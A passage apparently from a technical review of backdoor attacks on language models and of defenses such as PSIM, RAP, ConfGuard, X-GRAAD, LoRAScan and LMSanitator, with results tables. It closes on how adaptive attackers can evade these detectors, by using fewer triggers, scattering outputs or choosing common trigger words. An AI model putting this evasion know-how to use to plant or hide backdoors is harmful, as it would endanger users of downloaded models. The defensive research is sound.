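| BERT, SynAttack | 91.34 → 85.96 | 88.03 → 39.71 |
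| RoBERTa, BadNet | 93.97 → 93.92 | 99.96 → 0 |
| RoBERTa, InSent | 94.69 → 94.67 | 98.64 → 0.18 |
| RoBERTa, SynAttack | 94.03 → 93.35 | 72.71 → 10.56 |
| LLaMA, BadNet | 95.50 → 94.34 | 100 → 0 |
| LLaMA, InSent | 95.55 → 94.01 | 100 → 0 |
| LLaMA, SynAttack | 93.03 → 91.49 | 87.02 → 43.78 |

PSIM worked almost perfectly against word and sentence triggers on RoBERTa and LLaMA. It was weaker on BERT, where it also rejected more clean text. SynAttack, which uses sentence structure as its trigger, was the hardest attack to detect on every backbone. When the attacker had used SST-2 itself to poison LLaMA, SynAttack still succeeded on 55.67% of triggered texts. But on AG News, PSIM reduced SynAttack's success rate on BERT from 99.03% to 7.80%, so structural triggers are not always hard to detect.

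The first ASR in the table, 4.95%, is probably too low. The filter doesn't depend on the user's own add-on, and in the same test the ASR with LoRA was 7.92% after filtering, so at least 7.92% of triggered texts must have passed the filter. The trigger failed on the P-tuned model in only 0.70% of cases, so that model's ASR should have been at least 7.2%. The 4.95% figure may be a misprint or come from a different run.

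Defenses that rewrite the input did much worse than PSIM against sentence triggers. With InSent on LLaMA, the attack success rate (ASR) was still 94.16% with ONION and 93.94% with translation into German and back. SCPD, which paraphrases every input into a fixed sentence structure, did better than PSIM against SynAttack on LLaMA, with an ASR of 27.72%, but clean accuracy fell to 82.42%.

With LoRA, PSIM also cut BadNet's ASR from 100% to 5.39% on Vicuna and 2.09% on MPT, two other 7-billion-parameter models. On a BERT backbone without a backdoor, PSIM lowered accuracy on SST-2 by 0.14 to 1.08 points, depending on the user's add-on. That loss is small for routine use, but Zhao and colleagues measured it on only one backbone and one dataset.

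The type of second add-on matters. For the P-tuned BERT model with BadNet, the results vary with how the user trains PSIM.

| How the user trains PSIM | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 88.72 | 3.63 |
| P-tuning | 90.17 | 4.95 |
| Prompt tuning | 89.73 | 7.95 |
| LoRA | 90.24 | 15.36 |
| P-tuning v2 | 88.13 | 27.46 |

P-tuning v2 did worst on both measures. Size may be part of the reason, since a larger add-on can memorise more of the random labels, which would make it confident about some clean texts, and can also disturb the backdoor more. Size can't fully explain the result, though, because full fine-tuning changes far more parameters and left the lowest ASR.

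### Choosing the threshold

Zhao and colleagues set the threshold by hand, at 0.7 or 0.75 depending on the model, and list this as a limitation. They compared five values from 0.6 to 0.8 and found that 0.7 worked best overall. They also report that very high thresholds tend to reduce clean accuracy. The algorithm implies the opposite, because a higher threshold should reject fewer texts of every kind, which should raise accuracy and let more triggers through.

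A user has no triggered texts but can count how many clean validation texts a threshold would reject. To test PSIM, Kim and colleagues chose, from six thresholds between 0.52 and 0.7, the smallest that lowered validation accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. For tasks with more than two labels, they multiplied the threshold by $2/L$, where $L$ is the number of labels, because chance-level confidence falls as $L$ grows. With four labels, a threshold of 0.7 becomes 0.35, and chance is 0.25. This procedure limits false alarms but doesn't measure how many triggered texts the filter will miss.

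An ordinary classifier is well calibrated if its predictions are right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The second add-on has no right answers to learn, so its confidence needs to stay near chance on text it has never seen. With InSent on BERT, its confidence was too high on at least 6% of clean texts, which PSIM rejected even though the ordinary model had classified them correctly. Texts that are easy to predict may be the most likely to be wrongly rejected, because training with random labels has to undo more evidence for their label. The false-alarm rate could also rise if the topics or style of incoming text change after the user has fixed the threshold.

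PSIM requires a second training run, and it runs every text it accepts through the model a second time, which roughly doubles inference time. Kim and colleagues object that each task needs its own second add-on, which undermines the modularity and memory savings of PEFT. However, the extra storage is small if both add-ons share one frozen backbone.

### Watching confidence under a perturbation

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *RAP*, measure how far the model's confidence falls when they add a specially trained word to the text. They argue that attackers train the trigger to override the surrounding text, so a small addition should hardly affect the prediction when the trigger is present. When they added the trigger "cf" to random words, a BERT model with a BadNet backdoor labelled 99.56% of the resulting texts "positive".

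The user picks a label to protect, such as "not spam", and a rare word. They then adjust only that word's embedding, using clean texts with the protected label. Let $D(x)$ be the drop in the protected label's probability when the word is added to the start of text $x$. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RAP}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\lambda\,\max(0,\,c_{\text{low}} - D(x)) + \max(0,\,D(x) - c_{\text{up}})\big].$$

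The first term pushes the drop above a minimum $c_{\text{low}}$, for example 0.1. The second keeps it below a maximum $c_{\text{up}}$, so that the word doesn't become strong enough to override a trigger as well. The weight $\lambda$ is normally 1.

The user sets the threshold at the first percentile of the drops on clean texts, accepting a false-alarm rate of 1%. When the model gives a new text the protected label, the user adds the word, runs the model again, and rejects the text if its confidence drops by less than the threshold. For example, confidence might fall from 0.95 to 0.80 on a clean text, which passes, but only from 0.999 to 0.995 on a triggered one, which is rejected. The altered embedding can serve as a one-token soft prompt, so the method works with a frozen backbone.

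Yang and colleagues tested RAP against three attacks on five datasets, with a false-alarm rate of about 1%. It missed at most 1.35% of triggered texts in 14 of the 15 tests and 9.67% in the other. When they first tuned the poisoned models on a clean dataset, RAP missed between 0% and 8.86%. Each check takes at most two runs of the model, whereas ONION computes perplexity once for the whole text and once more for every word.

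RAP protects one label at a time. To protect every label, a user has to train a word and set a threshold for each, which is manageable for a spam filter but laborious for a task with dozens of labels.

### Why both methods fail on task-agnostic backdoors

Kim and colleagues tested PSIM and RAP on RoBERTa with task-agnostic backdoors. PSIM's usual threshold of 0.7 was mostly ineffective, so they retuned it as described above. For RAP, they allowed a false-alarm rate of 5%. The table gives the any-trigger ASR in percent. Without a defense, the ASR was above 98% in every case.

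| Attack and add-on | PSIM, SST-2 | PSIM, AG News | PSIM, HSOL | RAP, SST-2 | RAP, AG News | RAP, HSOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POR, adapter | 0.00 | 99.95 | 97.46 | 94.29 | 96.94 | 100 |
| POR, LoRA | 56.22 | 77.37 | 0.06 | 99.82 | 100 | 100 |
| POR, prefix tuning | 0.00 | 0.17 | 99.95 | 99.76 | 99.84 | 100 |
| NeuBA, adapter | 56.50 | 96.88 | 98.91 | 88.40 | 89.49 | 94.20 |
| NeuBA, LoRA | 99.77 | 88.40 | 99.78 | 97.85 | 99.12 | 92.56 |
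| NeuBA, prefix tuning | 94.93 | 98.48 | 99.78 | 98.88 | 99.78 | 99.89 |

PSIM stopped POR almost completely in four cases and failed badly in most of the others. Against BadPre, it left the ASR within 2 points of the undefended figure in all nine tests. The main exception to these poor results was UOR on BERT, where PSIM was the most effective of the defenses Kim and colleagues compared.

Kim and colleagues explain that a task-agnostic attacker doesn't train the model towards any label, so the probabilities for triggered text need not be more extreme than those for clean text. The attacker fixes only the output vector, and the confidence at that vector depends on the classifier the user trains later. With random labels, the training doesn't determine that confidence.

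This may also explain why PSIM's results are so uneven. All texts with the same trigger produce nearly the same output vector and should get nearly the same confidence, so a threshold will tend to catch all of them or none. The results for POR on BERT and SST-2 fit this pattern. After PSIM, the most effective of the six triggers still worked every time with all three add-ons. The average success rate over the six was 33.12% with adapters, 33.31% with LoRA and 66.62% with prefix tuning, which is very close to what it would be if two, two and four of the triggers always worked and the rest never did.

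RAP's failure is harder to explain. If a trigger holds the output near a predefined vector, an extra word should barely change the confidence, and RAP is supposed to detect that stability. RAP may fail because it checks only texts with the protected label, while the any-trigger ASR counts errors towards every label. Kim and colleagues don't state which labels they protected. With POR and adapters on SST-2, RAP reduced the average ASR from 99.94% to 66.68%, which is consistent with detecting two triggers and missing four. The trained word may also disturb the backdoor. LMSanitator's search shows that training an input against a poisoned backbone can activate the backdoor, and RAP's word might do so by accident. Separate results for each label and trigger would help to distinguish these explanations.

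### Confidence in generated text

PSIM has no direct equivalent for generated text. Its second add-on spreads confidence over a short list of labels, but an open-ended answer has no such list. Replacing the training answers with random ones would teach the model to write unrelated text, and it is unclear what level of confidence would then count as normal.

*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looks for a "sequence lock", a long run of tokens that the model predicts with near certainty. In an ordinary answer, the probability of the most likely token drops wherever several continuations are plausible. A backdoor that makes the model write a fixed sentence tends to remove these drops because training repeats that sentence so often. If an attacker poisons 10% of 10,000 training examples, three passes over the data train the model on the target sentence 3,000 times and on each clean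 answer only three times.

ConfGuard counts consecutive tokens whose top probability exceeds 0.99, and resets the count whenever a token's does not. If the count exceeds 10, ConfGuard stops the generation and flags the input. The test needs no second model or extra run, and it increased the average response time only from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds.

Wang and colleagues tested the defense on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with five triggers: a word, a sentence structure and three writing styles. The target output was a command that downloads and runs a malicious script. The results are averages over the five triggers.

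| Dataset | Triggered inputs detected (%) | Clean inputs flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SIQA, questions about social situations | 99.43 | 1.65 |
| UltraChat, general conversation | 99.30 | 5.27 |
| CommonsenseQA, general knowledge questions | 97.00 | 7.77 |

Triggers based on style and structure, which defeat many input filters, made little difference to ConfGuard because it examines only the output. ONION detected at most 20% of triggered inputs on average in the same tests. CleanGen, which compares the model's token probabilities with those of a second model, detected 71% to 94%. But it flagged 54% of clean inputs on CommonsenseQA, took 2.4 times as long as normal generation, and requires the second model to be trusted and have the same vocabulary.

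ConfGuard's main weakness is that it can flag clean inputs whose answers are predictable. If half of an answer's tokens passed the 0.99 threshold independently, the chance of 11 in a row passing from a given starting point would be about 1 in 2,000. If 90% passed, it would be 31%. In one test with Qwen2.5 on CommonsenseQA, ConfGuard flagged 60.12% of clean inputs. Wang and colleagues suspect that Qwen had already seen similar questions in training. The answers also followed a set form beginning "The answer is", which leaves little room for the wording to vary. Standard licences, code templates and famous quotations could cause the same problem in everyday use.

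The method also assumes that the attacker wants the model to output one fixed piece of text. A backdoor that slants the model's opinions or lengthens its reasoning, as in BadReasoner, may never produce a locked sequence. Wang and colleagues counted a triggered input only if the output contained the whole target sentence, so their detection rates do not cover partial or altered versions. Detection on CommonsenseQA was also weak when the attacker had poisoned only a small share of the training data.

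The evidence has another gap for inherited backdoors, because Wang and colleagues planted their backdoors through LoRA training and tested the models without tuning them again on clean data. Further tuning could lower the model's confidence in a few tokens of the target sentence, which would reset the count even if the model still wrote the full sentence.

Agents would need wider monitoring because they plan, retrieve documents and use tools over many steps. *BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a trigger introduced at one of these stages can persist into later ones, so a filter that checks only the user's message or the final answer could miss it.

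## Adding noise and resetting poisoned modules

A defender can also disrupt a backdoor by adding noise to the input to corrupt the trigger, or by resetting the part of the model that responds to the trigger. Noise is more practical when the poison is in the frozen backbone, because resetting the backbone usually means unfreezing it. If the poison is in a part that the user can replace, such as a downloaded LoRA adapter, soft prompt or classification head, the user can remove that part.

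### Adding noise to the suspected trigger

*Unmasking Backdoors* (Das, Chen and Bhuyan, 2025) introduces X-GRAAD, which looks for a token that dominates both the model's attention and its prediction. The method changes no weights, so it can be used with a frozen backbone.

The method first averages the attention matrices of every head in every layer. Let $\bar a_{jk}$ be the average attention that token $j$ pays to token $k$ in a text of $n$ tokens. The attention score of token $k$ is the total attention it receives, minus the average total for the text. Each token has exactly 1 unit of attention to give, so that average is always 1:

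$$\text{Attn}_k = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \bar a_{jk} - 1 .$$

The gradient score measures how strongly a small change in the token's embedding $e_k$ would affect $\ell$, the model's score for its predicted label, compared with the average token:

$$\text{Grad}_k = \frac{\lVert \partial \ell/\partial e_k \rVert_2}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} \lVert \partial \ell/\partial e_j \rVert_2} .$$

X-GRAAD multiplies the two scores for each token and takes the highest product as the text's anomaly score. For example, a trigger that receives 3 units of attention and has four times the average gradient scores $(3-1)\times 4 = 8$, while an ordinary opinion word with 1.5 units and twice the average gradient scores 1. A token with below-average attention gets a negative score no matter how large its gradient is, so the method could miss a trigger that controls the prediction but receives little attention.

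The user normally sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores on clean validation texts. When a text's score exceeds the threshold, X-GRAAD inserts or replaces one or two characters in the most suspicious tokens, so that "mn" might become "mxn", and classifies the altered text. A false alarm adds a typo to the text, whereas many filters would reject the text.

Das and colleagues tested the defense on classifiers with three task-specific backdoors: BadNet; RIPPLES, which trains the poisoned weights to withstand later tuning; and LWS, which learns which words to substitute as triggers. The table covers nine tests per backbone, one for each attack on each dataset (SST-2, IMDB and AG News).

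| Backbone | Lowest ASR with X-GRAAD (%) | Highest ASR with X-GRAAD (%) | Hardest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0 | 0 | none |
| DistilBERT | 0 | 9.0 | BadNet, IMDB |
| ALBERT | 0 | 20.1 | LWS, SST-2 |
| RoBERTa | 0 | 26.9 | LWS, AG News |
| DeBERTa | 2.1 | 48.5 | BadNet, AG News |

The defense works very well on BERT but less well on the other models. In the hardest DeBERTa case, ONION left an attack success rate of only 3.9%. In the hardest ALBERT case, the defense's clean accuracy was also low, at 81.5%, compared with 92.4% for ONION.

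ALBERT needed a different threshold as well. It uses the same weights in every layer, which compresses the anomaly scores, so Das and colleagues lowered the threshold to the 65th percentile. At that setting, X-GRAAD alters about 35% of clean texts. They justify the 65th percentile as roughly one standard deviation above the mean, but in a normal distribution that point is the 84th percentile. A user with an unfamiliar backbone and no triggered texts would find it hard to know when to adjust the threshold.

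The method assumes that one token carries most of the trigger's effect, which held for three short phrases that Das and colleagues tried on BERT. With "a crimson echo", "crimson" dominated the scores, and corrupting the suspect token reduced the ASR from 100% to 5.8%. However, their threat model covers only short, rare triggers, and a trigger based on sentence structure or style may have no single token that carries most of its effect.

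On SST-2, X-GRAAD took 44 to 50 seconds, compared with about 28 for RAP, 120 to 124 for ONION and more than 1,000 for fine-tuning the model on clean data. Unlike fine-tuning, X-GRAAD adds computation after deployment. Each text needs a backward pass to calculate the gradients, and each flagged text needs another forward pass.

### Weaker results on task-agnostic backdoors

Das and colleagues tested X-GRAAD against one task-agnostic attack, BadPre on BERT, and the attack success rate (ASR) on SST-2 was 0.3%. X-GRAAD did much worse against NeuBA and two versions of POR in the Patronus paper, where Zhao and colleagues used it as a baseline. They also tested reinitialization, which resets the last Transformer layer, the pooling layer or both before the user tunes the model. Each cell gives the ASR on SST-2, then the mean ASR over nine classification tasks, in percent.

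| Attack | No defense | Reinitialization | X-GRAAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuBA | 75.92 / 45.2 | 39.65 / 35.0 | 57.49 / 44.6 |
| POR-1 | 100 / 90.3 | 98.95 / 86.5 | 89.57 / 77.9 |
| POR-2 | 99.55 / 91.0 | 99.54 / 80.7 | 90.48 / 78.0 |

A clean model misclassified 11.5% of triggered texts on average, so both defenses left most of the backdoor's effect in place. X-GRAAD raised the ASR in some tests, for example from 26.85% to 39.35% for NeuBA on a Twitter dataset.

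Several things could explain the gap between the two teams' results. Zhao and colleagues put three copies of the trigger into each text when they poisoned the models. If their test texts also had several copies, corrupting one would leave the others working, and the copies would split the attention that X-GRAAD is meant to detect. Averaging over all layers may also hide the signal, since Kim and colleagues found that the attention peaks in poisoned models vary from layer to layer. Both teams fine-tuned every weight, so neither tested X-GRAAD with PEFT.

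### Which resets break the freeze

Resetting the last Transformer layer replaces part of the backbone with random values. In the smaller BERT, that layer holds about 7 million of the model's 110 million weights. A low-rank update could hardly rebuild a whole layer from random weights, so the user would have to train it in full. The layers below it could stay frozen, but tuning would be only partly parameter-efficient, and every task would need its own copy of the new layer. RoRA also disturbs the backbone by applying dropout to the frozen weights during training, but it restores them afterwards.

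The pooling layer is a small layer between the summary token's output and the classification head. A user can reset it and train it together with the head while keeping the Transformer layers frozen. However, POR and NeuBA corrupt the summary token's output before it reaches the pooling layer. If the new pooling layer and head together compute a function $g$, all texts with the same trigger will therefore give nearly the same result, $g(\text{PV})$. The reset may change which label the trigger produces, but the trigger will still override the rest of the text.

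Resetting the last layer could help if the attacker's training concentrated the backdoor there, but the results for POR suggest that earlier layers already contain much of it. The published results have a single entry for reinitialization, so they don't show which reset worked better.

### Discarding a poisoned add-on

A poisoned LoRA adapter on a trustworthy backbone is much easier to deal with. The adapted layer computes with $W + sBA$, so setting $B$ to zero leaves exactly the original weights $W$. In Fu and Gao's poisoned chat models, this reduced the ASR to zero from initial values of 60.4% to 100%. Removing an adapter network or a soft prompt restores the backbone in the same way. A user can also replace a poisoned classification head, which is small enough to retrain on a modest amount of data.

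Resetting a poisoned adapter works only if the adapter is separate from the backbone. If someone merged the adapter's update $sBA$ into the backbone weights $W$ before publishing the model, the backdoor is in the backbone, and the user needs the original weights to remove it. Discarding an adapter that the user trained on a poisoned backbone doesn't help either, because the backdoor is in the backbone.

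Discarding an adapter also removes everything useful that it learned. One of Fu and Gao's clean adapters made a small Qwen2.5 model answer technical requests with concise commands. With the adapter, replies averaged 56 characters, compared with 141 for the base model. The base model keeps its general abilities when the adapter is discarded, but the user has to train the specialised behaviour again. Training that adapter on 1,000 examples took only about nine minutes, so the main obstacle may be the data. Many people download an adapter because they don't have the examples to train one.

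It therefore matters whether the adapter is poisoned. Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) describe a classifier in *PEFTGuard* that detects backdoors from an adapter's weights, without running the model. They trained and tested it on 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters. Its accuracy was nearly 100% in most cases, and it also worked on some attacks, PEFT methods and adapter ranks absent from its training data. The user needs no triggered texts, but training the classifier requires many adapters labelled as clean or poisoned.

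Sun and colleagues also looked for ways to keep a flagged adapter. The most effective was fine-mixing, which reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 7.2% with a clean accuracy of 96.12%. Fine-mixing needs clean weights, which are available to someone who added an adapter to a trusted backbone but not to the user of a poisoned backbone.

With LoRAScan, the filter that checks for spikes in the vectors from $A$, the user can keep a suspect adapter and reject individual prompts. If $M$ is the size of the largest vector that $A$ produces for any token in the prompt, and $\bar a$ is the average size, the spike score is

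$$M \log\left(1 + \frac{M}{\bar a}\right),$$

which is high when one token produces a much larger vector than the rest. LoRAScan standardises these scores and averages them over the LoRA updates that it monitors. Across 75 poisoned adapters, it accepted 96.59% of clean prompts, and a check took about 30 milliseconds. Obidov and colleagues had chosen a threshold that about 99.9% of clean prompts should pass if the scores followed a normal distribution. The actual rate of false alarms, 3.41%, was more than 30 times what that implies, possibly because they calibrated the filter on only 40 general prompts.

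Repeated alarms from LoRAScan would give a user good reason to examine or discard an adapter, although LoRAScan doesn't decide whether the adapter is poisoned. Its tests show why a user needs to know whether a backdoor is in the backbone or the adapter. Obliviate, which trains an add-on to suppress a backdoor in the backbone, had almost no effect when the backdoor was in a downloaded adapter. On a DeepSeek model with a backdoor that inserts negative phrases, the trigger still worked every time.

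### Training a new prompt away from the infected one

A user with some clean data can replace a poisoned soft prompt with a new one. In *BAPLe++*, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) propose using the poisoned prompt as an example of what to avoid. Their method, DePLe, is for medical models that compare images with text. One encoder turns an X-ray or tissue image into a vector, and another does the same for each possible diagnosis. The model then chooses the diagnosis whose vector is most similar to the image's. Both encoders stay frozen, and the user trains a soft prompt placed before each diagnosis.

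In the attack, the prompt and a faint noise pattern are trained together, so that an image with the noise and a small visible patch receives the attacker's diagnosis. To repair the model, the user starts a fresh prompt $p$ and keeps the infected prompt $p'$ fixed. With $C$ diagnoses $y_i$ and a text encoder $f_T$, the objective is

$$\min_p \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(p) - \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C} \big\lVert f_T([p;y_i]) - f_T([p';y_i]) \big\rVert^2 .$$

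The first term trains the new prompt on the task, using 32 images per diagnosis in the tests. The second rewards moving the text vectors away from those of the infected prompt. All the vectors have length 1, so the squared distance between any two can't exceed 4. The reward is therefore bounded, unlike Obliviate's amplification loss.

Khan and colleagues measured the ASR on images that did not already belong to the attacker's target class. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average fell from 96.4% to 39.6%. The results ranged from 5.1% for MedCLIP on a COVID-19 X-ray dataset to 66.6% for QuiltNet on colorectal tissue images. Clean accuracy rose in nine of the 12 cases and fell by at most 5.9 percentage points in the others.

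It is unclear how much the second term contributes to the lower ASR. A fresh prompt has never been trained with the trigger, so discarding the old one might work as well. Khan and colleagues report that the gain in clean accuracy disappears without the second term, but they give no ASR for that version. Some of the remaining ASR may have other causes. The patch and noise could mislead the image encoder directly, and on a hard dataset the model will sometimes choose the attacker's diagnosis by ordinary error. For example, BioMedCLIP classified only 35.9% of clean images correctly on one X-ray dataset after the repair.

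### Removing only the backdoor direction

A user who has no data to train a replacement might prefer to remove the backdoor from a LoRA adapter and keep the rest. Fu and Gao tested projection methods, which delete selected directions from the adapter's matrices. Their basic version runs the model on 12 clean prompts, with and without each of six added phrases. For a prompt $x$ and a phrase $t$, it records how the phrase changes the adapter's output in each layer:

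$$\delta(x,t) = BA\,\big(z(x\oplus t) - z(x)\big),$$

where $z$ is the average vector that enters the adapted matrix. From the 72 differences it calculates the direction $u$, of length 1, along which they vary most. It then removes that direction from $B$:

$$B' = (I - uu^{\top})B .$$

The adapter can no longer produce any output along $u$. The six phrases don't have to include the trigger, and polite endings such as "thank you" also worked. Fu and Gao explain this with the singular values of $B$. Multiplying by $B$ stretches its strongest direction most, so the differences tend to line up with that direction whatever phrase caused them. In a poisoned adapter, that direction often carries the backdoor as well.

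In under five seconds, the projection reduced the ASR on a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 60.4% to zero, measured on 240 test prompts. It also reached zero in five of the six other model configurations. The exception was Spark-X2.6-4B, where the ASR fell only from 17.5% to 16.2% because the backdoor was spread over all eight of the adapter's rank directions and removing one made little difference. When the trigger was a double negative, which is a feature of sentence structure, the projection with polite phrases left an ASR of 54.2% on the Qwen model.

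The projection can also damage a clean adapter, because it removes the strongest direction whether or not that direction is malicious. The adapter that had made the model give 56-character replies produced 119-character replies after the projection. The repair therefore makes sense only when a user has some reason to suspect the adapter.

The method works only if the backdoor is confined to a small update. If an attacker poisoned the backbone itself, the user has no separate $B$ to examine and no clean $W$ to return to, so these results don't transfer to inherited backdoors.

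### What five poisoned examples reveal

An ASR of zero might mean the backdoor is gone or only inactive. To find out which, Fu and Gao merged each repaired adapter into its base model, attached a new LoRA update and trained it on five poisoned examples. If much of the backdoor remained, the model should relearn it faster than a clean model. The table gives the ASR in percent on 12 prompts. The final column gives the loss on the poisoned examples during the first pass, where a low value means the model learned them easily.

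| Starting model | Before training | After one pass | After two passes | First-pass loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean base model | 0 | 0 | 100 | 2.270 |
| Poisoned adapter with $B$ set to zero | 0 | 0 | 100 | 2.266 |
| One direction removed from $B$ | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0.399 |
| Earlier two-sided projection | 0 | 91.7–97.2 | 100 | 0.480–0.685 |
| DSE | 0 | 0 | 100 | 1.981 |
| DSE-BA | 0 | 0 | 25.0 | 2.646 |
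| Clean adapter, 1,000 examples | 0 | 0 | 41.7 | 3.020 |

The clean base model is the essential control. It also learns the backdoor by the second pass, so only the first pass can reveal a residue. The first-pass results show that the standard projections left a large residue, while setting $B$ to zero left none.

The residue matters most if an attacker can slip a few poisoned examples into the user's later training data. Such an attacker could also poison a clean model almost as quickly. Fu and Gao did not test whether further training on clean data alone would revive the backdoor.

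DSE, an improved method, removes six directions from $B$ and six from $A$, leaving at most two of the adapter's eight. The first-pass attack success rate then fell to zero on Qwen2.5-0.5B, including in a larger test with 50 prompts and three random seeds. On InternLM2.5-1.8B it was still 100%, even though the first-pass loss rose from 0.16 to 1.63.

DSE may also remove most of the adapter's benefit. On held-out answers, the repaired model had a perplexity of 24.11 (lower is better), compared with 24.59 when Fu and Gao discarded the adapter. By this measure, retraining on 100 clean examples, which takes just over a minute, could be a better use of a user's time than using DSE, if they have the examples. However, perplexity can fail to reflect specific skills, and Fu and Gao warn against using it as a substitute for testing the task itself.

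DSE-BA fills the six vacant directions with the strongest directions of a clean adapter. This lowered perplexity to 6.54 and slowed relearning of the backdoor. After two passes, the ASR was 25.0% on the 12 prompts and 43.3% in the larger test, but by the third pass it was 100%. The resistance seems to come from what the clean adapter has learned. When Fu and Gao randomly rotated that adapter's output directions without changing its singular values, its own second-pass ASR rose from 41.7% to 100%.

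DSE-BA requires a clean adapter, which weakens the case for using it. In the larger test, the clean adapter had a second-pass ASR of 42.0%, about the same as the repaired one. A user with a trusted adapter for the same task could therefore use it and discard the poisoned one. DSE-BA would be more useful if the poisoned adapter had a valuable skill that the clean one lacked, but only two of the poisoned adapter's eight original directions remain to preserve that skill. With a reference adapter trained on just 100 examples, the ASR in the larger test was 5.3% after one pass and 81.3% after two.

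## What attackers who know the defense can do

An attacker can study a published defense before releasing a poisoned backbone, and the code for LMSanitator and Patronus is freely available. Researchers call an attack adaptive if its designer knows which defense will be used. Every defense depends on some typical feature of backdoors, such as unusual attention to the trigger, and an adaptive attacker tries to build a backdoor without that feature. But the backdoor often needs that feature to work well, so the attacker may have to give up reliability, accuracy on clean text or control over the label.

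The measurements below come from the developers of LMSanitator, Patronus and Obliviate, who each attacked their own defense.

### Planting fewer triggers

Attackers usually plant several predefined vectors (PVs) to improve their chance of getting a useful label, but each PV also gives LMSanitator's search another chance to succeed. Wei and colleagues therefore used POR to poison models with only one or two PVs. The table gives the percentage of these models that the search detected. The rates are consistent with 30 models per cell.

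| Backbone | One PV, word trigger | One PV, phrase trigger | Two PVs, word triggers | Two PVs, phrase triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, large | 77 | 80 | 83 | 93 |
| RoBERTa, base | 97 | 97 | 90 | 97 |
| BERT, large | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| BERT, base | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The attacker gained much of an advantage only with the larger RoBERTa. With one PV and a single-word trigger, 7 of 30 models escaped the defense, compared with 2 of 30 in the ordinary POR test with six PVs. Chance could explain part of that difference.

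This leaves the attacker with fewer labels to choose from. Suppose that each PV is equally likely to produce any label, independently of the others. With six PVs, the chance that at least one produces the label the attacker wants is 98% in a two-label task and 82% in a four-label task. With one PV, the chances are 50% and 25%. This is a serious limitation for an attacker targeting a particular victim, but less of a problem for one who uploads a model for thousands of users and attacks whichever services turn out to be vulnerable.

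The defender can respond by searching longer. Each round of the basic search had a one-in-20 chance of success on the larger RoBERTa. At that rate, 30 rounds would find a single PV 79% of the time, close to the measured 77%. Searching for 90 rounds would find it 99% of the time and would take about 48 minutes instead of 16. However, 30 rounds already flagged 7 of 60 clean models of this type when the search examined the summary token. If each further 30 rounds flagged clean models at the same rate, false alarms would rise from 12% to 31% over 90 rounds.

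### Scattering the outputs

LMSanitator looks for prompts that make the outputs for different texts nearly identical. Wei and colleagues tried to hide this pattern by training the backdoor to spread those outputs apart. They used 30 models at each of five strengths and tuned them on AG News with P-tuning v2. These are the results for POR on the smaller RoBERTa, in percent. "Control" is how often a trigger produces the label that the tuned model gives to the trigger on its own.

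| Scattering | Clean accuracy | ASR | Control | Models detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 92 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Weak | 90 | 99 | 97 | 100 |
| Medium | 89 | 78 | 38 | 50 |
| Strong | 88 | 41 | 18 | 3 |
| Strongest | 85 | 21 | 10 | 0 |

The table shows that LMSanitator is robust to a narrower range of adaptive attacks than the paper suggests. It will probably catch an attacker who needs a trigger to produce one label almost every time, but an attacker who only wants the model to make mistakes has a much better chance of evading it. At medium strength, half of the models escaped detection, and the average attack success rate (ASR) was still 78%.

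The models that escaped may have had weaker backdoors than those LMSanitator detected, and the paper doesn't report their attack success rate separately. But even if the attack always succeeded on the detected models, the escaped models would still average 56%. With strong scattering, 29 of 30 models escaped, and about 40% of attacks on them still worked.

Losing control over the label also matters less to an attacker when there are only two labels. If a spam filter misclassifies a spam message, the message gets through, which is all the attacker wants. Wei and colleagues use a spam filter to illustrate the threat but tested scattering only on AG News, which has four labels.

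Medium scattering reduced clean accuracy by 3 points compared with the weakest setting. A user with no clean copy of the backbone would have little reason to find this suspicious. The attacker must choose the strength carefully, because a small increase can ruin the backdoor, but they can do this before releasing the model by tuning it on a task of their own.

The results for BToP were similar. At one setting, the attack success rate (ASR) was 86%, control was 52%, and 37% of the models escaped. With slightly more scattering, every model escaped, but the ASR fell to 32%.

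These tests cover the initial scan of the backbone but not the monitor that compares live outputs with stored PVs. If the scan finds nothing, the user has no stored PVs and so no reason to run the monitor. Even if the scan succeeds, scattered outputs might be harder for the monitor to match, because no single vector represents them well.

### Making the outputs or the trigger less unusual

LMSanitator also depends on the trigger moving the output far from normal. Wei and colleagues tested an attack that pulls triggered outputs towards clean ones by penalising the Wasserstein distance between the two, which measures how far one set of points would have to move to match the other.

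This attack barely affected clean accuracy, but it was less effective than scattering at evading detection. With POR, LMSanitator detected 87% of the models at an ASR of 83%, and 60% at an ASR of 40%. With scattering, it detected 3% at an ASR of 41%. This may be because a classifier mislabels triggered text only when the text's output is somewhere unusual, so pulling the outputs back directly weakens the backdoor.

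For BToP, the test did not include penalties strong enough to find the limit. At the strongest penalty tested, the ASR was still 84%, control was 61%, and 23% of the models escaped. A stronger penalty might have let more models escape while keeping the ASR high enough to be useful to the attacker.

An attacker can also use a common word as the trigger. Some of the clean sentences in LMSanitator's search would then already contain the trigger, so adding a prompt that activates the backdoor should change the model's outputs on those sentences less. Wei and colleagues tested POR with rare, moderately common and frequent words, but they had to combine the frequent words into phrases because training the backdoor on the words alone failed.

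Common triggers did not help the attacker. On every backbone, the search detected at least 93% of the models with moderately common or frequent triggers. The lowest rate, 77%, was for rare words on the larger RoBERTa. Wei and colleagues suggest that rare words lie near the edge of the embedding space, which the search takes longer to reach. The four rare-word results are identical to those for single-word triggers with one PV, so the two tests may have used the same models. If they did, the single PV may explain the 77% as much as the rare word does.

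Using a common phrase as the trigger also risks exposing the backdoor, because ordinary users would sometimes type the phrase and set off the backdoor by accident.

### Making different triggers look alike

Zhao and colleagues designed three attacks on the trigger-word search in Patronus, their own defense. One moved triggered outputs closer to clean ones, one scattered the outputs for each trigger, and one moved the outputs of different triggers closer together. They tested all three on the smaller BERT with single-token triggers, then fine-tuned the whole model.

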